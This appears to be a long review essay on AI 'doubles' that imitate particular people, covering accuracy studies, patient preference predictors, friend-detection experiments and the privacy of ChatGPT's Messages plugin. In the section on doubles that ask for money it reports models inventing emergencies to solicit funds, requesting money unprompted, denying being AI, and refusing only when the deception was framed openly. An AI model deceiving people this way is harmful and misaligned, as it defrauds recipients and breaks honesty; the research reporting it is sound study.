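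Other models did not do much better. The researchers tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, and their best configuration reached a correlation of 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that even 500 answers contain too little information about how somebody will respond to something new.

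### Why another study reports much higher figures

An earlier test of the same kind of double, on the same panel, had looked far more encouraging. In Toubia, Gui and colleagues' *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the panel, the doubles were about 72 per cent accurate on questions the researchers had held back. When the people answered again later, they matched their earlier answers with about 82 per cent accuracy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a "relative accuracy" of 88 per cent. That figure came without a comparison to doubles that used only demographic facts, so readers couldn't tell how much of it came from knowing the individual.

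The best-known high figure for the accuracy of doubles comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave doubles the transcripts and compared their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with the participants' own. The first version of the paper reported 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this figure, too, is relative, meaning that the doubles matched the participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants themselves did when they repeated the survey two weeks later.

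Park and colleagues revised the paper in November 2026, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in place of an older model, and now give the raw figures.

| How the answer was predicted | General Social Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Double using demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Double using the interview | 69.4% |
| Double using the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
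| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

On the relative scale, the best of these doubles would score about 92 per cent. The raw figure is more useful to anyone relying on a single answer, because it shows that the double's answer differs from the original's more than a quarter of the time. Some of those mismatches are on questions that the original also answers inconsistently.

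The first version of the paper also reported a much higher correlation than Peng's group found, because the two groups calculated it differently. Park's group correlated each participant's answers with their double's across many questions, while Peng's group correlated the answers to each question across many people. Suppose a survey asks people how much they love their children and how much they enjoy filling in tax forms. Nearly everyone will give a high number for the first and a low one for the second. A double that gives only typical answers will follow the same pattern, so its answers will correlate well with almost anybody's. But it gives the same answers for every participant, so it can't show who enjoys tax forms more than other people do.

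The surveys also differed in content. A long interview about someone's life covers many of the same topics as a survey about religion, family and politics. Park and colleagues removed questions that closely duplicated the interview, but they estimate that the transcripts still contain the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Many of the tasks in Peng's studies were new and less related to anything the participants had described.

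The revised paper answers part of Peng's criticism. Doubles that used only demographic facts matched a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, 75 per cent of the time and matched the people they represented 61 per cent of the time. With interviews and surveys, they matched the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and the people they represented 73 per cent. This is good evidence that detailed material about a person can make a double reflect that person's attitudes.

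The improvement disappeared when participants played games for real money, such as one where they decided how much of a sum to share with somebody else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the doubles with the most information, 0.27 for doubles with only demographic facts, and 0.28 for guessing the average choice. A double might therefore reproduce what somebody believes about religion but predict their generosity no better than guessing the average would.

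Three of the paper's authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and another holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. Participants consented only to academic research, so the company may not use their interviews.

### When an imitation seems more authentic than the person

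Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, found that audiences often can't spot a double's mistakes. This makes low fidelity harder to contain. They collected 520 answers that 112 politicians, journalists and other public figures had given on *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, and told GPT-4 Turbo to answer each question as the same person. The model received only the question and the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article, with no samples of their speeches or writing.

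In June 2024, 948 British adults rated the answers without knowing that a machine had written some of them. They rated the imitations more authentic, coherent and relevant than the real answers. The difference in authenticity was large when each participant saw only one answer to a question and small when they saw the real and generated answers side by side. Participants gave lower authenticity ratings to real answers that the researchers had attached to the wrong public figure, so they were not simply accepting everything.

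The comparison favoured the model in one respect, because the panellists were speaking live while the model produced tidy paragraphs. A few participants noticed this when they learned the truth. The difference could explain why the imitations seemed more coherent, but it makes the authenticity result more worrying, because a polished imitation can apparently seem more authentic than the politician's own answer.

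Participants who compared the imitations with the real answers judged that about half differed in content. The researchers examined 50 of these differing pairs, and in 13 the model had taken a different position from the real person. In others, either the person or the model had dodged the question, or both had argued for the same position in different ways. From this small sample, the researchers estimate that about 13 per cent of all the imitations took a different position. At that rate, if five panellists each answered three questions, about two of the 15 imitations would misstate a panellist's position. Similarity in content had little relation to how authentic an imitation seemed, so a convincing answer gave no assurance that the position was right.

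### Misrepresentation with consent

Consent does not make a double more accurate. Nobody had asked the 112 panellists for permission, but if they had all agreed, the model could have given the same answers, and just as many would have misstated their positions.

Misrepresentation harms the person being modelled, who may have to disown a position or lose the trust of people who wrongly attribute it to them. It also harms third parties, who may vote, buy or argue on the basis of an opinion that person never held. More than 85 per cent of the participants in the *Question Time* study wanted any use of AI in debates to be made explicit, but they could not have learned from a label which answers the real panellist would reject.

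The mistakes can also be systematic. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, doubles gave answers more favorable to algorithms in hiring than their originals did, and rated online targeting as less of an intrusion on privacy. Somebody who dislikes automated hiring could therefore have a double whose answers support it. The doubles' answers also varied less than the people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, so unusual opinions tended to disappear. The doubles were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Park and colleagues found smaller gaps by education and income when they added interviews and surveys, so richer material may reduce this unfairness.

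Originals who try their doubles before release, as the five-condition test suggests, may miss these problems if they judge the answers by how familiar they sound. A better check, based on what Dennett did, would have the original answer a set of questions before seeing the double's answers. The operator would then compare the positions and ignore the style. The questions should include subjects on which the original disagrees with people of a similar background, because a double is most likely to give a typical answer there. A public figure could then limit the double to subjects on which it does well.

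### Speaking for a patient who cannot speak

Unlike a councillor, who can correct her double the next morning, a patient who has lost the ability to make decisions cannot correct hers. If the double's output wrongly indicates that she would refuse treatment, doctors may let her die.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Six months after doctors resuscitate her, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue. In many countries, they should follow the principle of substituted judgment, under which a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to choose what the patient would have chosen.

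Relatives often wrongly predict what a patient would want. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found mistakes in about a third of cases, and Earp and colleagues write that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Many also find the responsibility very distressing. In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool that would predict a patient's wishes from a large survey of people with similar characteristics, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts. Critics objected that it would treat patients as members of a group and ignore their own values.

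The personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, is meant to meet that objection. Earp and colleagues propose to fine-tune a language model on a patient's own material, such as emails, social media posts, health records and answers to medical questionnaires. The family and doctors could then ask the model what the patient would probably want and how strongly. Ideally the patient would have agreed to this in advance and chosen which material to use. The family would still take part in the decision, using the prediction as additional evidence.

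Earp and colleagues' case depends largely on how poorly relatives judge what a patient would want. A tool that is right more often than relatives could be worth having even if it makes many mistakes, and it might help relatives feel less alone with the decision. The paper also answers the objection that a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons. If a husband remembers his wife saying she would refuse a feeding tube, doctors would take that seriously even if he never understood why. Earp and colleagues argue that it would be inconsistent to demand more of a P4.

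#### Does the evidence support it?

In their 2024 proposal, Earp and colleagues cite the Dennett model as evidence that a P4 is feasible, describing its answers as convincingly similar to Dennett's. They acknowledge that the research concerned style and argument, not medical choices. It is therefore weak support for a tool whose sole purpose is to correctly predict which treatment a patient would choose.

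The later debate relies on Park's interview study. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite its doubles' accuracy as about 85 per cent. One of their critics, Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, writes that the doubles were correct 84 per cent of the time. Both appear to treat the relative figure as the share of answers the doubles got right, which is closer to 70 per cent even with a newer model.

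Earp and colleagues had not completed and formally tested a P4 by April 2026, but they report that Starke and colleagues had published a similar prototype in *NEJM AI*, built with somewhat different machine-learning methods. Its accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, about as good as or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. Two of its developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the P4 as overly optimistic. The result makes the proposal more credible, although nearly three in ten predictions were wrong.

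It is also hard to know whether such a figure would hold for patients like S. Researchers can test a predictor by comparing its predictions with the choices healthy people make in hypothetical medical scenarios, but people may choose differently when they are actually ill. Nobody can ask a patient who never recovers whether the prediction was right, and a patient who does recover may have changed their mind because of the illness. Earp and colleagues accept these limits but point out that they apply equally to predictions by relatives, so the fair test is to compare both methods on the same scenarios.

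#### Marchegiani's objection

Marchegiani argues that a P4 is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If a patient's messages show what she wanted, her family should read the messages themselves, because fine-tuning would discard the date, the recipient and whether she was joking. If the messages show nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer in her style, using patterns from the general population. Marchegiani imagines a model that has linked Chinese takeaways and horror films with refusing life support, and so predicts that a patient who likes both would refuse it. Her family might mistake this prediction for evidence of her values.

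The argument overlooks how much of what people write falls between revealing their views and revealing nothing. In Park's study, transcripts contained the answer to only about one in ten survey questions but gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. A patient might never mention feeding tubes but write for years about her faith, her fear of dependence and her grandmother's last illness. A model could help bring such material together.

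But some of Peng's findings support Marchegiani's worry about what happens when the evidence is thin. Doubles given hundreds of a person's answers were hardly more accurate than doubles given 14 demographic facts, and they drifted towards typical answers. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 might show that S would want to continue feeding even if most women like her would not. A personalised tool would be most valuable in that case, but a double that drifts towards typical answers is also most likely to fail there. Her family could then receive the prediction for an average young woman, written in a style that sounds like S. Earp and colleagues recognise that fluent, confident text could lead people to rely on a P4 too much, and suggest that it should state how uncertain each prediction is.

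Marchegiani's alternative is a "patient preference retriever". It would search the patient's messages and documents for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. Relatives could see that S made a remark about life support at 19 after watching a film, and give it little weight. They could still be misled if the software missed an important message, but it would not produce a made-up preference. Until trials show that a P4 can predict unusual choices as well as common ones, the retriever is the safer tool for irreversible decisions.

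A P4 could be more useful before a patient loses the ability to decide. Ballantyne and Style suggest using one to draft an advance directive, a document that records a person's wishes about future treatment. The person could then correct the draft and approve it. Earp and colleagues welcome this suggestion. It would not help someone like S, who collapsed without warning at 26, unless her doctors had offered it while she was well.

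## Friends trying to tell a double from the person

A friend can compare a double with years of small talk with the person, and might notice a wrong joke or a missing memory that a reader of the person's books would miss. Three recent experiments tested this with doubles built from private messages. Their results look inconsistent, largely because the judges had a different task in each experiment.

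### A game with a friend and an impostor

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation. The Personal Imitation Game, which Wellyanto and colleagues proposed in 2026, tests whether a machine can pass for a particular person to people who know them.

Three people who know each other join a text chat. The target behaves naturally, the impersonator pretends to be the target, and the interrogator has up to ten minutes to decide which is which. They discuss a set problem, such as how to get a frightened baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid unrelated personal questions, because asking "What did I give you for your birthday?" would end the game immediately.

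The researchers first ran the game without any AI. Ten groups of three friends played three rounds each, and the interrogator picked the right person in 17 of the 30 rounds, or 56.7 per cent. Guessing could easily produce that result. Interrogators who chose wrongly still rated their confidence at 72 out of 100 on average, compared with 86 for those who chose correctly.

Close friendship seemed to help both those trying to spot the fake and those trying to pass it off, since a close friend knows what to look for and what to fake. The closest group got all three rounds wrong, while the two next-closest groups got all of theirs right, but ten groups are too few to establish a pattern.

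If friends can't reliably tell each other from a human impostor while planning an elephant rescue, a double can fool them without being a very good copy. The topic gives the real person few chances to mention something only he would know.

### The double's results

For the second study, the researchers recruited 20 friends of the lead author, in pairs, and let them believe that every player was human. In the first round, the double took the author's place, one friend impersonated him and the other friend judged. The judges chose the double over the human impostor in 7 of 10 games. The second round involved only humans, to keep up the deception. In the last round, each friend had to choose between the author and his double, and they chose the author in 13 of 20 games.

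The results don't establish that the double imitates the author better than his friends can, or that it imitates him too poorly to replace him. If the judges had tossed coins, a result at least as uneven as the 7 to 3 split in the first round would have come up about 34 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as the 13 to 7 split in the last round about 26 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent before they rule out luck, which would have taken a split of at least 9 to 1 in the first round or 15 to 5 in the last.

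The results also don't show that friends were only guessing. In a study this small, 13 correct choices are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 43 to 82 per cent. The double would be at least as convincing as the author at the low end of that range, while his friends would detect it about four times out of five at the high end.

Even with more games, the rounds would have been hard to compare, because the double's role was not the only thing that changed between them. By the last round, all the friends had read the double's messages, and half of them had spent a round impersonating the author. Having seen the double before might have helped them recognise it or made its style seem like his. In the last round, the author also had to answer two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself, while a separate copy of the double handled each chat. Wellyanto and colleagues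 therefore warn against reading much into the double's apparent drop from 70 per cent to 35 per cent.

The study also tested a double of only one person, who helped design the system, supplied the data and chose the judges from his friends. All 20 judges were men, and many were software engineers or doctoral students. A double of someone who writes less, or whose friends are less used to chatting by text, could do much better or worse.

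The researchers did not test a double that had only a written description of the author, so it is unknown how much his archive of messages contributed or whether the double needed his correspondents' words.

### What gave the double away

At the end of each session, before revealing the truth, the researchers asked the friends whether they had suspected that a player was an AI. Six of the 20 said yes. The question may have prompted some of them to reinterpret what they had seen, and the researchers had no comparable figure from people who had played only with humans. The other 14 reported no suspicion, including some who had correctly picked the author over his double, so people can sense that someone is not their friend without guessing that it is a machine.

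The double tended to overdo the author's style. One friend complained about too many emojis, and another noticed that it had used "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. A third pointed out that the author often says "let's gooooo" at the end of a conversation, while the double said it far too early. Only someone who talks to the author would notice that kind of mistake.

Other clues came from how the double took part in the discussion. It repeated points that people had already made, summed up the whole discussion in one message and gave vague answers to direct questions. When one friend called it incompetent, it didn't respond, although the real author "would've pushed back". It also made little use of the information it had about his life. The author mentioned New Orleans, where he and a friend had been to a bachelor party, and this helped the friend identify him. The double was given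 the same exchange but ignored it.

However, five of the seven friends who chose the double over the author said they had relied on style. A friend checking whether a message is genuine should therefore pay more attention to what the person remembers, wants and objects to than to their slang.

Some of these weaknesses may have come from the instructions. Telling the model to stay on topic, for example, could have discouraged it from arguing. But it repeated phrases even though the researchers had told it not to repeat its own messages. The double ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that was several generations old when the results appeared. A newer model might avoid the repetition and the misplaced catchphrases, so friends may not be able to rely on these clues.

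### When friends know they may be talking to an AI

In an earlier experiment, reported in *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) told their judges what to look for. They built doubles of 12 people and recruited 114 judges who knew them at least slightly. Each judge chatted for three minutes with either the real person or a double, then decided whether the partner was human or AI. Some opening topics called for personal knowledge, such as a favourite holiday, while others mainly tested style, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

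The best double passed as human in 44.4 per cent of its conversations. This should be compared with the real people's score of 70.5 per cent, not with 50 per cent. The gap is too large to put down to luck, so the judges could tell the difference to some extent. But they also took the real person for an AI in almost three conversations out of ten. This makes the six suspicious friends in the Personal Imitation Game harder to interpret, because a similar share of people might suspect an AI when none is present.

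The best double used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, which the researchers fine-tuned on the person's messages and gave a searchable memory of their life. Doubles built by prompting larger commercial models did worse, and wrote too enthusiastically and too neatly. The best of these, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 25 per cent of the time, and one using GPT-4o passed 5 per cent of the time. *Modeling Real-Time Interactive Conversations as Timed Diarized Transcripts* (Tanzer, Ahdritz and Melas-Kyriazi, 2024) had reported the same problem in models imitating nine years of chats between two of its authors. One of them rated the results from 0 to 6 for how well they captured the pair. The best fine-tuned model scored 4.4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.8, although GPT-4 Turbo wrote more coherent conversations.

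These results may understate what prompting can do. The prompted doubles in *IMPersona* saw one sample chat of 15 to 38 messages, along with selected memories, while the double in the Personal Imitation Game received far more old messages with each prompt.

#### How little data it takes

Shi and colleagues stress that a convincing double requires little data or money. Fine-tuning cost less than $5 in computing. With 500 examples of a person's replies, the small model passed 25.4 per cent of the time, about the same as the best prompted double, which used a much larger model. With 4,000 examples, the small model passed 35.1 per cent of the time. The 44.4 per cent figure required an average of about 13,000 examples per person.

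Being close to the person did not reliably help participants spot the double. The doubles deceived some family members, and friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted the person. How often participants texted the person and how much they had used AI were the only personal factors that significantly predicted whether they could spot the double. A mother who usually phones her son may know him very well but know little about how he texts.

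The most reliable way to catch a double was to ask about something current, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show or the weather where the person was. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, because the doubles stayed in character. Questions about the news will be less useful against a double that can search the web, but it may still lack information about the person's day, such as where they had lunch.

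#### Doubles that ask for money

Shi and colleagues also report that every model they tested eventually took part in deceptive impersonation, including inventing emergencies to get money. In one example, a double based on Claude told the person's "mom" about a car accident and a concussion, then asked for help with more than $2,000 in medical bills. The recipient offered to send the money immediately.

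Many of the models refused when the researchers asked them directly to deceive someone. But when the researchers gave a double the details of a payment account, it asked for money without being told to. The refusals therefore depended on how the operator presented the task, and a fraudster would have no reason to present it honestly. These results show that a provider can't test a model's safety only by asking it to commit fraud and checking whether it refuses. The models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

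### Why strangers preferred the copies

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates judges who know the person being imitated from judges who don't. The researchers used more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build five versions of a double. They collected replies to 60 questions, half about everyday matters and half about opinions. For each question, judges ranked the real reply and the five imitations by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer.

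The seven judges who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years put the real reply first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics, significantly preferred one double's replies to the real ones.

That double had a searchable memory of the volunteer's past but no fine-tuning. Doubles of this kind did worst with the friends, while those that combined fine-tuning with memory or retrieval did best. The strangers seem to have favored replies that sounded like a sensible person with the right background, whereas the friends knew how the volunteer wrote.

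One question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or small ones. The volunteer chose big cities, for the chance to meet all kinds of people. The reply from the double that the strangers liked also leaned towards big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted to slow down and enjoy a small town. On average, the judges in this example ranked that reply last among the five imitations, though someone who had never met the volunteer would have little reason to object to it.

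The study had one volunteer and 12 judges, so its exact results could depend heavily on who took part. The doubles also used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and judges saw single replies and couldn't ask follow-up questions. But the difference between friends and strangers matters for most practical uses of doubles, because a recruiter questioning a job seeker's double, or a customer writing to an executive's, usually knows the real person about as well as those strangers knew the volunteer.

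### What each experiment asked its judges

The three sets of results are compatible because the judges had different tasks. In the Personal Imitation Game, friends had to choose between two people in a live conversation. They were looking for a human impostor and had no reason to think about machines. In *IMPersona*, acquaintances faced one partner at a time and knew that it might be an AI. In the Individual Turing Test, friends could compare the real reply with five imitations, so even a small difference in wording could decide the ranking.

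The scores measure different things, so the three doubles cannot be ranked by comparing 35 per cent with 44 per cent. A double that friends pick half the time in the Personal Imitation Game is as convincing as its original. In *IMPersona*, the judges were suspicious of everyone and the real people passed only about 70 per cent of the time, so a double would need to reach that rate to match them. In the Individual Turing Test, six replies compete for first place, so random choice would give each of them about 17 per cent.

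Together, the experiments give good evidence that people who know the person being imitated can do better than chance when they compare replies or watch for an AI. But even judges who were watching for an AI accepted the best double in *IMPersona* more than four times out of ten. The evidence is much weaker for live conversations in which nobody has mentioned AI, because only the small Personal Imitation Game tested that.

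### People who are not looking for a fake

All of these judges knew that they had to judge something, which people normally don't expect when a friend messages them about dinner. Wellyanto and colleagues expect doubles to pass more easily in everyday use, because people generally assume that others are who they claim to be. None of the three experiments tested this prediction.

The closest test involved strangers and invented characters. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied how AI might be used in romance scams. They told 22 participants they would text two people for a week, but one was an AI. Some briefly doubted that the AI was human, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of it. When it forgot a participant's name, an excuse about being forgetful was enough. On the last day, 46 per cent installed a harmless app at the AI's request,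 compared with 18 per cent at the human partner's.

After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Hindsight probably made the clues look more obvious than they had been. Still, the participants apparently had enough information to tell the two apart but didn't use it, because nobody had given them a reason to. This is the best support for the prediction about everyday recipients. It doesn't show that a double could fool someone's friends in the same way, because the participants had no real person to compare the AI with.

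*Are you an AI?* (2026) examined how often clients of a text-based crisis service themselves raised the possibility that their counsellor was an AI. Clients suspected an AI in 0.8 per cent of conversations in June 2024 and 2.6 per cent in March 2025. All the counsellors were human, so these suspicions were false alarms, and the figures don't measure how many clients would have noticed a real AI.

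Clients who suspected that their counsellor was an AI cited reasons that included repetitive replies and unanswered questions, two of the clues that gave away the lead author's double in Wellyanto's study. Busy people behave this way too, so a recipient can easily find an innocent explanation. Most counsellors replied that they were human, and more than half of the clients told this became less suspicious. A double could also claim to be human. When Gressel and colleagues instructed three commercial models to play a human and then asked whether they were AI, none said yes.

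#### A journalist's double calls his friends

Some evidence points the other way. In 2024 the journalist Evan Ratliff connected a clone of his voice to ChatGPT and had it phone colleagues, friends and strangers without warning. On Radiolab's *Shell Game* (2024), he said that his colleagues mostly weren't fooled, although they often realised only that something was wrong, not that they were talking to an AI. On Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), he said that later versions fooled some people, but that even the better ones were often detected quickly.

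These are anecdotes, and a phone call offers clues that a text doesn't, such as a wooden voice or an awkward pause before each answer. His wife also knew that he was cloning his voice, and a lawyer friend had already received a call from an earlier version, so both were more likely to be suspicious. Even so, the calls are a reason not to assume that unsuspecting people will believe anything.

The double also spoke to a therapist who had never met Ratliff. She noticed nothing seriously wrong for the first half of the session. As the odd delivery and delays accumulated, she wondered whether he was too anxious to speak and was typing answers for a bot to read aloud.

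A double is therefore likely to do best in short, routine messages, where the recipient has little to examine and no reason to examine it. It should do worse in a long conversation with a close friend, who can bring up anything they have done together and isn't limited to preset topics. Both expectations fit the evidence, but neither has been tested directly. A direct test would compare how often friends question a double's ordinary messages with how often they question the person's own.

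### The ethics of deceiving the judges

Telling the friends about the double in advance would have changed what the Personal Imitation Game measured, because they would have started looking for a machine, as the judges in *IMPersona* did. An ethics review allowed the researchers to withhold the truth until the end of each session, when they explained the AI's role. A facilitator watched every game and could stop it if the double revealed somebody's private information, but the double never did. Each friend received the $10 prize for every round involving the double, whether or not it fooled them.

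During the games, the double failed the disclosure condition of the five-condition test, but failing one condition doesn't by itself make the experiment wrong. The deception was brief, the subject was trivial and the friends soon learned the truth. Wellyanto and colleagues treat the deception as necessary for the measurement, and say that doubles in real use should generally identify themselves.

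Shi and colleagues needed less deception for *IMPersona*. Their participants knew the purpose of the study and learned after each chat whether they had been talking to an AI. The researchers also used messages only from correspondents who had agreed, whereas the Wellyanto study had no such agreement. *IMPersona* shows that researchers can ask correspondents first, although they may end up with less data.

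A debriefing corrects a false belief but may not undo the belief's effects. One participant in the romance-scam study said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Gressel and colleagues had limited the experiment to a week partly to reduce the risk of emotional attachment. Ratliff's therapist had spent a session trying not to drive an anxious client away from therapy. At their next session, Ratliff told her the truth and apologised. She was unnerved but not angry.

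Testing doubles on unsuspecting friends would be harder to justify than a ten-minute game, because the messages would be part of their real lives. A friend might change plans, share a secret or lend money because of a message the real person never wrote. Researchers could reduce these risks by asking friends to agree months in advance to a study that might mislead them at some point, limiting the double to trivial subjects and revealing the truth the same day. The friends might still be slightly more alert than usual, so the results would probably underestimate how often a double would fool people who hadn't agreed to take part in a study.

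## ChatGPT in Apple Messages: the people at the other end of the conversation

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's messages in Apple's Messages app on a Mac. The user has to approve this access, but the people who write to that user do not, and nobody tells them about it. In the Personal Imitation Game, the researchers told the friends afterwards, but a friend who gets a message through this plugin may never find out that ChatGPT wrote it.

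### What the plugin can reach

The plugin covers iMessage (Apple's own encrypted service), ordinary SMS texts, and RCS, a newer standard that also works with Android phones. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) lists some requests that OpenAI suggests, such as replying to someone to offer a few free evenings for dinner or adding birthdays mentioned in messages to a calendar. ChatGPT can also summarise whom the user talks to and about what, which The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* considers much more revealing than writing a text.

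Sataua (2026) reports in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that users must install a plugin and grant ChatGPT several macOS permissions before it can search their messages. One of these, Full Disk Access, lets it read files that macOS normally keeps from other programs. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks at messages only when the user asks for something that requires them, and that it does not build an index of the whole history.

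OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's desktop app stores conversations on the user's computer by default. If the user chooses to keep a conversation in the cloud, any messages quoted in it are stored there too, and may stay until the user deletes them. ChatGPT may also draw on them for its "Memories", the details it keeps about a user for later conversations.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* points out that OpenAI processes a user's conversation with ChatGPT no matter where the user stores it. The Next Web complains that the release notes do not specify which parts of a message thread leave the Mac to be processed. A friend's text may therefore pass through OpenAI's systems even if the only lasting copy stays on the user's Mac.

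OpenAI was not the first to do this. By April 2026, Anthropic listed a plugin for its programming agent, Claude Code, that read the same local message database and sent replies.

### How close it comes to a double

The plugin is an agent that writes messages from the user's own account, in threads that may go back years. The recipient therefore has every reason to think the user wrote them, even if the wording is bland. The doubles in the earlier experiments, by contrast, had to convince people through what they wrote.

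When the user reads and approves each draft, ChatGPT is closer to a ghostwriter than to a double. The user decides to send those words and can fairly be held to them. ChatGPT comes much closer to being a double if the user asks it to write as they would and lets it send replies they haven't read.

A user who wants such a double already has much of the material. For the Personal Imitation Game study, the lead author extracted his iMessages from the database on his Mac. Wellyanto and colleagues describe collecting messages from several platforms as laborious and requiring custom scripts. The plugin gives ChatGPT access to the Messages part of such an archive without any of that work. Access doesn't guarantee a good imitation, since the double in the Personal Imitation Game study overused the catchphrases of the person it imitated.

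OpenAI's "dots", always-on assistants that it introduced in September 2026, show another way to put an agent in a messaging app. The Japanese announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), calls a dot the user's "other self" in a heading and says that dots learn a user's preferences and way of thinking. But when users text their dot, as *OpenAI now lets you text your ChatGPT Dot agent* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes, they know they are writing to an agent, and no friend mistakes it for them.

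The difference will matter more as these assistants take on tasks that involve other people. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced a wider release on 2 December, gives the example of a dot that notices a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. If the dot writes to the volunteers as itself, it is a personalised agent, but if it writes from the organiser's account, as the organiser, it raises the same questions as the Messages plugin.

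### The people nobody asked

Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, told Fortune that if he installed the plugin, everyone he messaged would have a third party in the conversation and "they will never be notified". Since they don't know about it, they can't refuse, change the subject or move to another app. In a group chat, one participant who installs the plugin exposes what everyone else wrote.

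Walsh compares the plugin to spyware. End-to-end encryption protects a message as it travels from the sender's device to the recipient's, but the recipient's device has to decrypt it for the recipient to read. The plugin reads the decrypted message, so it doesn't need to break the encryption. If a copy then ends up on another company's servers, hackers, insiders or the authorities could try to obtain it from them, which Walsh calls a "side door".

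Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, finds "spyware" a little too strong, because spyware works without the user's permission and this feature is off until the user turns it on. He is right about the word, but his reason concerns only the Mac's owner, and Walsh's complaint is about everyone else. Richardson also says that the plugin adds "significant risk" to a channel that people have considered secure.

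The archive in the Personal Imitation Game study gives an idea of how many people one person's decision can affect. It covered 2,949 correspondents on six platforms, of which the plugin would reach only Apple Messages. iMessage accounted for about 1,300 conversations (28 per cent) and 77,000 messages (18 per cent). One man's archive can't show what is typical, but even with a tenth as many iMessage conversations, one person's consent would open 130 of them to the plugin.

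Half of the conversations in the archive contained five messages or fewer, while the longest contained 10,004. The people affected therefore include a few who have confided in the user for years and many who may barely remember the user. Asking close friends for permission would be easy, if sometimes awkward, but asking everyone would not be practical.

### Contextual integrity

Wellyanto and colleagues use contextual integrity, an idea the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, to explain what is wrong here. People share information under the norms of a particular setting, and passing it into a setting with different norms can wrong them even if it was never a secret. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer.

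On this view, sending someone a private message doesn't imply consent for it to enter a system with different rules on how long it's kept, whether a company may train models on it and who can obtain it by law. This approach is more useful than asking whether the message is "private", because the answer depends on where the message goes. A friend who texts "I've left Tom, don't tell anyone yet" has already told the user, and her concern is who else can learn about it.

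The idea also distinguishes between uses of the plugin that a blanket objection would treat alike. If the user asks ChatGPT to find the restaurant that this friend recommended, it uses her message for roughly the purpose she sent it. If the user asks, with the same permissions, for a profile of all their friends' relationships, ChatGPT uses what she confided about Tom for a purpose she never imagined.

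Norms may change, as defenders of the plugin could point out. If most people come to use such assistants, everyone may expect software to read their texts, and this flow of information would no longer break anyone's expectations. But people can get used to something because they have no way to refuse it, so widespread use would be better evidence that correspondents accept the practice if they had been able to refuse.

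### What European law leaves out

People can't normally use Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to make a friend delete old texts or stop searching them, because the regulation does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Without this household exemption, anyone who kept an address book would have to meet the same kinds of obligations as a company with a customer database.

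Wellyanto and colleagues stress that the exemption puts this activity outside the regulation's scope but does not grant permission for it. The exemption doesn't settle whether the user has treated a friend fairly, and the user may still owe a duty of confidence from another source. They also think the exemption is unlikely to cover a research project like their own.

A user's exemption also doesn't extend to the company whose software they use. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to businesses that provide the means for household processing. A correspondent might therefore have rights against OpenAI that they don't have against their friend. But nobody tells them that OpenAI has processed their messages, which they would need to know to use those rights.

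The exemption is also hard to apply when one phone is used for both work and private life. A landlord who asks ChatGPT to search a tenant's texts is not engaged in a purely personal activity, even if the same phone holds messages from family. The Next Web notes that message archives on company-managed Macs may mix work and private messages, and that OpenAI had published no guidance for administrators on this.

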